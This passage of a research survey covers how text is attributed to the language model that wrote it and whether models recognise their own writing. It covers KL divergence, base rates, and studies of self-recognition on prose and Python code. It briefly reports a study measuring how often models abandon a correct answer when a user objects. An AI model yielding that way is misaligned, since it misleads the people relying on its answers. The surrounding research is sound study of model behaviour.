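The average of this sum over A's texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.05 nats per token, which is a small difference. For example, the models could agree exactly on six tokens out of seven, and on the seventh A could pick one option 70% of the time while B picks it 30% of the time.

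Over 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, the average total is 10 nats. A text with exactly that total is about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as probable if A wrote it.

Individual texts vary around the average, and some of A's will look more like B's. If the totals follow a bell curve with mean $D$ for A's texts, their variance has to be $2D$, because the quantity is a log ratio of two probabilities. The classifier is then right with probability

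$$\Phi\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2D}}\right)=\Phi\left(\sqrt{D/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. At 0.05 nats per token, that gives 76% for 20 tokens, 87% for 50 and 98.7% for 200.

Longer texts keep making the source easier to identify only if the differences between models persist throughout the text. Schnell notes that more text can't make an ideal classifier less accurate, but its error need not approach zero without further assumptions. For example, if two models differed only in their opening words, the thousandth token would not help distinguish them.

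Separate texts by one model are closer to independent evidence than successive tokens are. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves an error bound for independent texts. If the distance between two sources for one text is $\delta$, one source's probability of producing a text in some set is exactly $\delta$ higher than the other's. Counting how many of $n$ independent samples fall into that set misidentifies either source with probability at most $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. With the minimum distance of 0.228 for the two Llama sizes, 200 texts by the same model would bring both error rates below 0.6%.

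Total variation never exceeds 1, so it doesn't add up over independent pieces the way log ratios do. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) gives a simple formula, correct up to constant factors, for the combined distance.

The invented figure of 0.05 nats per token is lower than the median divergences measured between real models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated the divergence between many open models from the probabilities they gave to 10,000 pieces of text. It reports the results in bits per byte, the unit that *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) recommends when models divide text into tokens differently. At about four bytes per token, the invented figure is 0.018 bits per byte. The median was 0.12 for copies of one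 small model that differed only in their random seed, 0.40 for a model before and after fine-tuning, and 2.2 for random pairs of models.

On that scale, 0.05 nats is very small. Kishino and colleagues found a difference of at least 0.15 bits per byte between sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, which would come to about 80 nats over 200 tokens. A difference that large should make two sizes of one model easy to tell apart, but Modarres and colleagues could distinguish the two sizes of Llama 3.1 only 61.4% of the time.

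Part of the gap must come from the texts. Kishino and colleagues used passages from the Pile, a large collection of mostly human writing, and models may disagree much less about the answers they write themselves. But the ideal classifier also has access to both models' probabilities, while the one Modarres and colleagues trained had to learn the difference from about 640 texts per model. So the best possible accuracy for such pairs of models could be far above 61%.

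### Similar answers from separable models

Several studies report that language models write alike, which seems to conflict with a classifier's 97% accuracy. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average for a pair of different models was typically between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river. Two of Alibaba's models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

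Modarres and colleagues took half of their prompts from the same collection, and their classifier still picked the right model family out of eight for more than 80% of the answers to these prompts. They tested different answers, from newer models, but attribution is evidently possible even with prompts that produce similar answers.

Much of the similarity comes from the shared prompt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from Jiang and colleagues' study and looked at pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to different requests. Some convergence remained, since Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 similarity two to three times as often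 as the pairs with different ideas.

A classifier can tell models apart even if their answers are similar on average, as long as the gap between models is large compared with the variation within each one. That variation is small. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. They count this repetition as half of the problem they describe, but it makes a model easier to recognise.

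Suppose model A compares time to a river in 85% of its answers and model B does so in 75%, and they otherwise use the same metaphors in the same proportions. The metaphor alone then gives a total variation distance of 0.10 and a best accuracy of 55%. A reader would reasonably call the two models unoriginal in the same way, but the sentence containing the metaphor also includes dozens of small choices that a classifier can use.

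Jiang and colleagues' data contain evidence that the models differ. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8, which they read as strong convergence, since completely distinct models would give 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the 50 would come from about 22 models if the answers revealed nothing about which model wrote them. The average of 8 is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, though neither extreme shows what 25 truly diverse writers would produce.

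*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares 18 models on 25 measures of their texts, using a scale better suited to this question. A score of 1 means that answers by two different models differ no more than two answers by the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly paired texts. Two models that score 1 on one measure could still differ on the other 24, and a classifier can combine all 25.

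### The probability that an attribution is right

A classifier with 97.1% accuracy is not necessarily right in 97.1% of the cases where it names a particular model. That also depends on the base rate, the share of texts that the model really wrote. If the classifier has accuracy $a$ for every model, spreads its errors evenly over the four rivals, and a model wrote a share $\pi$ of the texts, an attribution to that model is right with probability

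$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)\frac{1-a}{4}}$$

If a model wrote 2% of 100,000 texts, the classifier correctly identifies 1,942 of its 2,000 texts. It also wrongly attributes about 710 (0.725%) of the 98,000 texts by other models to that model. Only 73% of the 2,652 attributions to the model are therefore correct. This share would be 97.1% if the model wrote 20% of the texts, as in Sun and colleagues' test, and 12% if it wrote 0.1%.

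Schnell works through the same problem for detectors of machine writing. If a detector is right for 95% of human essays and 95% of machine-written ones, and 1% of all essays are machine-written, only 16% of the essays it flags are machine-written.

Attributions can be even less reliable when errors are uneven. Suppose that ChatGPT wrote 90% of the texts and DeepSeek 2%, and that the classifier attributes every ChatGPT text it misidentifies to DeepSeek. Even if it never mistakes the remaining models' texts for DeepSeek's, an attribution to DeepSeek is right only 43% of the time.

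An investigator who knows the base rates can correct for them. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of texts and its probabilities are well calibrated, multiplying each model's probability by its real share and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the right answer. The shares are usually unknown, but a large collection of texts allows an estimate. If the classifier gives a model a share $q$ of the texts, and its errors are the same as in testing, the model's real share is

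$$\pi=\frac{q-b}{a-b}, \qquad b=\frac{1-a}{4}$$

In the example, the classifier would attribute 2.65% of the texts to the rare model, and the formula recovers the true 2%.

The 73% is an average over all attributions to the rare model, and the evidence in a single text can be much stronger or weaker. In the earlier two-model example, a text with a total of 10 nats favoured model A by 22,000 to 1. If A wrote only 2% of the texts and B the rest, the odds that A wrote this one would still be about 450 to 1.

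## Comparing a model's recognition of its own text with the classifier

Self-recognition is a language model's ability to tell that it wrote a given text. When a model fails to recognize its own writing, a trained classifier's score on the same texts helps show whether they contained clues the model could have used.

### Why 97.1% and 10% can't be compared

Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of five chat models wrote a text 97.1% of the time. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models a similar task, and the models were right about 10% of the time. These two figures are poor evidence that language models are hopeless at a task a small program does easily.

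Bai and colleagues had each of the ten models write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 texts of about 500 words. The 20 prompts covered subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Each model then read the texts and chose the author of each from a list of all ten names. The models were right 10.3% of the time on the short texts and 10.9% on the long ones, where chance is 10%. (The paper's results section swaps these two figures, but its introduction and statistical appendix agree on this order.)

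The answers named a GPT or Claude model for 94.0% of short texts and 97.7% of long ones, although those models wrote only 40% of the texts. Accuracy on the long texts therefore couldn't exceed 42.3%, since answers naming a GPT or Claude model could be right for at most 40% of the texts and the other answers for at most 2.3%.

Some models' explanations suggest where the habit comes from. They often described GPT and Claude as top-tier models and credited them with any text that seemed well written. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of the pattern "not merely X but Y", but Gemini had written it, and Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in this collection. In another case, GPT-5 dismissed the name "gpt-5" on the list because it believed no such model had been released.

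Sun and colleagues' test differed from Bai and colleagues' in several ways. It had five candidates from five companies, whereas Bai and colleagues' list included three OpenAI models. Two of those, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, are hard to tell apart even with training, and Modarres and colleagues' classifier did so only 79.4% of the time. Sun and colleagues' classifier had also learned from 10,000 labelled answers per model, while Bai and colleagues' models saw no examples. On Bai and colleagues' texts, that classifier would misidentify every text by Kimi, GLM or Qwen, because it has no label for them.

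The language model's lack of labelled examples may matter most. In Dietrich's study, 40 labelled examples raised Claude's score from about 70% to over 99% on the same kind of text. A gap between a trained classifier and a language model not trained for the task can therefore come largely from the training.

### What a fair comparison needs

The classifier and the language model should judge the same texts in the same form. If the classifier's input includes bold labels and numbered lists, the language model's input should include them too.

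They should also make the same kind of choice, because picking one's own text from a pair is easier than judging a single text. Suppose that every text gives a judge some impression of being its own. The impressions follow one bell curve for its own texts and another for other texts, with the averages $d$ standard deviations apart. With the best possible cut-off, the judge's accuracy on single texts is

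$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Shown one text of each kind, the judge picks the one with the stronger impression, and is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A judge who is 75% accurate on single texts would be 83% accurate on pairs, without being any better at recognising its own writing.

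Yes-or-no questions need a measure that doesn't reward a habit of answering one way. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{own text}) + P(\text{no}\mid\text{other text})\right)$$

A model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%, and so does one that guesses.

Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written each text, and the results show why ordinary accuracy is misleading. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. One model was only 11.4% accurate on the long texts, so it must have said it had written at least 87% of the texts that weren't its own. A model that always answered "no" would have much higher accuracy, but both may have a balanced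 accuracy of about 50%.

The comparison should include simple rules, such as "pick the longer text". A model that always claims the longer text will appear to recognise its own writing whenever it writes more than the other model. The rule's score on the same pairs shows how much of the model's apparent self-recognition could be due to length.

Finally, researchers should state what information the model and the classifier each received, including the list of candidates, the original prompt, any labelled examples and any other clues to the answer. Barkhordar and Thapa found that an early version of their own test revealed the answer. The prompt named the two models that had written a pair of programs, in the same order as the programs appeared. Randomising the order of the programs didn't fix this, because the names moved with them. Eight of the ten runs with this prompt gave accuracies of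 86% to 99%. Grok 4 Fast, for instance, distinguished DeepSeek's programs from Claude's with 89.0% accuracy, which it could have done from the order of the names without looking at the code.

### One set of programs judged by models, rules and a classifier

Barkhordar and Thapa's study comes closest to meeting these conditions. It had language models attribute code to other models by name, as described earlier, and also tested whether five models could recognise their own code: DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each had written solutions to 257 short Python problems from MBPP, a public benchmark, and to problems from two other benchmarks.

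In the yes-or-no version, a model was given one solution and had to answer whether it had written the solution. A third of the solutions were its own, so always answering "no" would be 66.7% accurate. The table gives the MBPP results in percent. Ordinary accuracy counts refusals as mistakes.

| Model | Claimed its own | Claimed others' | Ordinary accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
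| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 61.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 65.7 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88 | 80 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 76 | 72 | 43.8 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 29 | 58.8 | 54.4 |

Claude Haiku has the highest ordinary accuracy and the lowest balanced accuracy. Its ordinary accuracy is high only because it almost never labeled a program as its own. GPT-5 never did so on any of the three benchmarks, and when it declined to answer, the reason it gave was usually that it couldn't know.

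Across the five models and three benchmarks, balanced accuracy ranged from 49.4% to 58.2%. Two of the 15 results, both for Grok, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the better of the two, Grok attributed 89% of its own solutions to itself, but also 72% of other models' solutions. The difference may reflect some ability to recognise its own solutions.

Barkhordar and Thapa trained a classifier to identify which of five possible authors wrote a single solution. It was 73.4% accurate, compared with 20% for chance, so single solutions contain usable clues. But the researchers didn't train a classifier for the yes-or-no choice, so there is no classifier score to compare with the 49% to 58%.

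In the pairwise version, a model saw its own solution and another model's solution to the same problem, and had to pick its own. The study's character-sequence classifier chose between the same two solutions after training on labelled solutions to other problems. The simple rules covered length, comments, docstrings (short descriptions of what a function does) and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function handles).

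The next table shows the results against GPT-5, along with GPT-5's result against Grok. For each pair, the rule was chosen after the results were known, as the best of seven on those same pairs, which gives it an advantage. All figures are percentages, and chance is 50%.

| Model looking for its own code | Other author | Model | Best simple rule | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9 | 97.5 (longer) | 99.2 |
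| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0 | 52.9 (longer) | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5 | 76.1 (no type hints) | 99.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5 | 94.4 (shorter) | 98.3 |

GPT-5's 81.9% accuracy is not strong evidence of self-recognition, because always picking the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time, and picking the one with a docstring 91.8%. GPT-5 seems to have relied on docstrings, since when exactly one of the two solutions had a docstring, it picked that one 85.4% of the time. Against Claude Haiku and Gemini, which also document nearly all their code, it did no better than chance.

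DeepSeek's result looks like the opposite of GPT-5's but probably has the same cause. DeepSeek writes short programs with few docstrings, and it usually identified the longer, better documented program as its own, when that program was GPT-5's. Across all 14 combinations of model and rival, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. Accuracy was 79% to 84% for models whose code was longer in at least 89% of pairs, and 29% to 41% for those whose code was longer in at most 11%.

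Barkhordar and Thapa then removed the clues that the rules used. A program deleted the docstrings, comments and type hints, replaced the names of local variables with v0, v1 and so on, and standardised the formatting. The solutions passed exactly as many tests as before. Some pairs became identical, and the researchers dropped them. These are the results, in percent, on the normalised code:

| Model looking for its own code | Other author | Model | Best simple rule | Trained classifier |
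|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 45.2 | 85.2 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 45.3 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 35.3 | 84.0 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 56.5 | 85.9 | 93.1 |

GPT-5 no longer succeeded, even though its solutions were still usually longer than Grok's and the classifier, retrained on the normalised code, could still tell the two models' solutions apart. Only Claude Haiku's score still differed significantly from chance. Haiku still picked the longer solution as its own about two thirds of the time, although its own was now the longer one in only 16% of pairs.

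Pairs that include GPT-5 are unusually easy for the classifier, because GPT-5 writes longer programs even without documentation. Normalisation lowered the classifier's accuracy much more on other pairs. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 65.4% on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, and from 73.4% to 40.7% on single solutions by the five models.

### The share of the signal a model uses

One way to compare a model with the classifier is to measure how far each gets above chance. If $a_m$ is the model's accuracy, $a_c$ the classifier's and $c$ the chance level, the share of the above-chance signal that the model used is

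$$\frac{a_m-c}{a_c-c}$$

For GPT-5 against Grok, this gives $31.9/49.2$, or about 65%. The length rule alone gives $47.5/49.2$, or 97%. A classifier's accuracy is only a lower bound on the signal in the texts, so the true share could be lower than 65%, but not by much, because the classifier is already 99.2% accurate.

On the normalised code, GPT-5's share is −11%. That is within sampling error of zero, since its 45.2% isn't significantly below 50%.

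GPT-5's share of the classifier's performance is also smaller when measured in bits than in accuracy. By the formula in the previous section, with two equally likely answers, GPT-5's accuracy of 81.9% means that its choices carried at least 0.32 bits about which solution was its own. The classifier's choices carried at least 0.93 bits, so GPT-5's share is about a third in bits, compared with about two thirds in accuracy above chance.

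DeepSeek's share against GPT-5 is $-19.5/48.3$, or −40%. A model that couldn't tell the solutions apart would score near 50%, with a sampling error of only about three percentage points over 239 pairs, so DeepSeek's score of 30.5% is too low to be the result of guessing. Reversing every answer would make it 69.5% accurate, which means it could distinguish the solutions to some extent but usually claimed the wrong one as its own. Each choice carried at least 0.11 bits of information, the same as for a judge who was right 69.5% of the time. Averaging a score of 30% with one of 80% would therefore wrongly suggest that models are guessing.

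These below-chance scores also depend somewhat on how the question is worded. With a paraphrased question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 40.2% and Claude Haiku's from 31.5% to 39.0%, both still well below 50%.

When both models in a pair have judged it, averaging their accuracies helps show how well they recognise their own code in particular. The average is 50% if both follow the same rule, such as claiming the longer solution, because one model's gain is the other's loss, and 100% if both recognise their own code perfectly. GPT-5 and Grok, which scored 81.9% and 41.1%, average 61.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Haiku average 39.7%. Barkhordar and Thapa's 14 results form seven such pairs and average 52.6% overall. By this measure, hardly any of the models' success came from recognising their own code.

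These results apply to short Python programs and to models that are no longer new. GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five, and the others were small, fast or older.

### Evidence that some models do recognise their own text

Other studies have found more recognition than this, especially in larger models and in prose. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on summaries, chat answers, safety questions and code, and found that models tend to claim whichever text seems better as their own. A strong model therefore appears to recognise its own text when the alternative is by a weak model, while a weak model scores below chance when the alternative is by a strong one.

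To allow for this, St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between two answers. They estimated how accurate each model would be against a rival with the same rating. The estimates averaged 59.9% for pairs of texts and 54.0% for single texts, where chance is 50%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 80B (78.4%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (75.0%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (72.2%) did much better than average on pairs.

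Quality alone can't explain these results, so they are evidence for self-recognition. But two models with the same rating can still differ in how long their answers are or how often they use lists, and St. Amand and colleagues note that they didn't control for length or correctness. They also didn't train a classifier on the same texts, so it is unknown how much of the available signal these models used. The three best models on pairs scored 51.4% to 61.5% on single texts. By the bell-curve formula, Qwen's 78.4% on pairs should correspond to about 71% on single texts, but it scored only 51.4%, so whatever helped it compare two texts was of little use with only one.

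*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports a higher figure than any of these estimates. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether it had written each of 40 one-sentence summaries, half its own and half by humans, and was right about 90% of them. With a sample this small, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%.

A model can tell its own text from human text more easily than from another model's, because it only has to notice that a machine wrote it. The same model also identified summaries by its base version, which was never trained as an assistant, as its own. G. states that Llama 3.1 70B can also distinguish its writing from other models', but the 90% comes only from the comparison with humans. In St. Amand and colleagues' tests against equally rated models, Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.0% on pairs and 52.5% on single texts. The two studies used different texts and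 prompts, so both studies' findings may be correct.

A model's internal calculations may also distinguish its own text from other text even when its answers about authorship don't. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token and high when it spreads probability over many tokens. Each model's average entropy was lowest on its own answers. If authorship made no difference, each model would have a one-in-five chance of this result, and the chance of all five showing it would be about one in 3,000.

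A model's answer when asked doesn't necessarily reflect this internal signal. G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had supplied the opening of its reply, and it could often tell. They could reverse its answer by altering its internal state, but only with changes unrelated to the internal measures of entropy and surprise. The answer and the drop in entropy therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms.

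Researchers can also read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had small models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, then fed the models both their own summaries and human ones. They averaged each text's activations at one layer and trained a simple linear classifier on the result. Without access to the original article, the classifier rated a random machine summary as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one 99.2% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, and 98.6% of the time for a model with only one billion weights. Guessing would give 50%. Ranking the summaries by the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to them was no better than guessing, at 47.9%.

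This shows that the activations contain information about authorship. But the judgment comes from a classifier that researchers trained on labelled texts, and the model only supplies the classifier's input, much as an embedding model did for Sun and colleagues. Activations from an unrelated model might separate the same summaries just as well. The comparison was again with human text. Ardoin and colleagues did separate several machine sources, but these were copies of one model to which they had added different artificial signatures.

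Training a language model can improve its recognition of its own text. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time without training for the task, and that fine-tuning improved models' self-recognition. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on a few hundred examples and found that the improvement usually carried over to other question formats and, less reliably, to other kinds of text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) improved recognition of single texts by editing a model's internal representations instead.

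After such training, the comparison with a classifier is fairer because both have learned from labelled texts, but it no longer measures what the model could do without training. St. Amand and colleagues also trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to identify an Alibaba model's text as its own, and this false recognition carried over to new formats too. The training evidently teaches a model to attribute to itself whatever style the researcher chooses.

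### Noticing a style, naming it and claiming it

To recognise its own text by style, a model may have to notice that one style differs from another, link the style to a name such as "Claude", and link that name to itself. These abilities are separate, and most of the disagreement between the studies is easier to understand when we know which ones each experiment required.

A model can notice a difference and still get the names wrong, as GPT-5.3-Codex did when it mostly swapped Claude Opus's programs with Gemini's.

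When Bai and colleagues asked the ten models "Who are you?", nine gave the right model family every time. GLM, the tenth, called itself Claude in half of its answers, so it might deny having written a text even if it correctly recognised the style as GLM's. The other nine could name their own family, so ignorance of their names can't explain their failure to identify their own text. Most of them never named their own family as the author of any text.

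A model can also claim a text without considering its style. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, showed 25 models the same message, changing only the label that marked it as written by the assistant, the user or the system. Asked who had written it, seven models recognised the message as theirs when it carried the assistant's label. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for that label and at most 0.07 for the others. By changing the internal trace that the label leaves, the researchers could make models deny writing their own messages or claim to have written a user's. This task would also be trivial for a classifier that saw the labels, so a study of style has to hide them.

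A model might sometimes claim a text without using the name, because the text is familiar or predictable. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B correctly disclaimed famous passages that it could predict very easily. But it does seem to judge whether a text sounds like its usual writing. When G. had it write summaries as various characters, it later claimed 89% of those it had written as a librarian and only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. The same weights produced both, so whether it was wrong to disclaim the pirate summaries depends on whether "you" in the question means the weights or the assistant character they normally produce.

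The table lists which abilities each kind of test requires.

| Test | Notice a difference | Link a style to a name | Link the name to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a model's confidence on its own and others' texts | Yes | No | No |
| Choosing which program a named model wrote | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naming the laboratory behind a text | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Who are you?" | No | No | Yes |
| "Did you write this?", with the role labels hidden | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

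"Possibly" allows for a model that relies on familiarity. A model can also answer the last question by claiming whichever text looks best as its own, which requires none of the three in any useful sense.

A model that can identify its own laboratory's texts doesn't necessarily recognise its own writing. In Desai and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed nearly every text by an Anthropic model to Anthropic, but it was also right about nearly every text by Google's and OpenAI's models. Gemini 4 Argon was almost as good at identifying all three laboratories, so Fable 5.2 needed no special access to its own habits. Several Claude models had written the Anthropic texts, and nobody asked Fable 5.2 whether it was the author.

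To demonstrate self-recognition, a study would have to show that a model identifies its own texts better than equally capable models can. Barkhordar and Thapa made this kind of comparison when they asked models which of two programs was better, without mentioning authorship. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also preferred Claude's solution 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. Only about 11 or 12 percentage points of the preference were therefore specific to Claude, and on normalised code its choices no longer differed significantly from Gemini's.

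The same control has also cast doubt on models' ability to predict their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models and model variants to predict, for example, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. A model's behaviour correlated about as well with its predictions for "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and better with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). No study has yet applied this control to authorship recognition with the strongest current models, the same prose for every judge, and a classifier trained on that prose.
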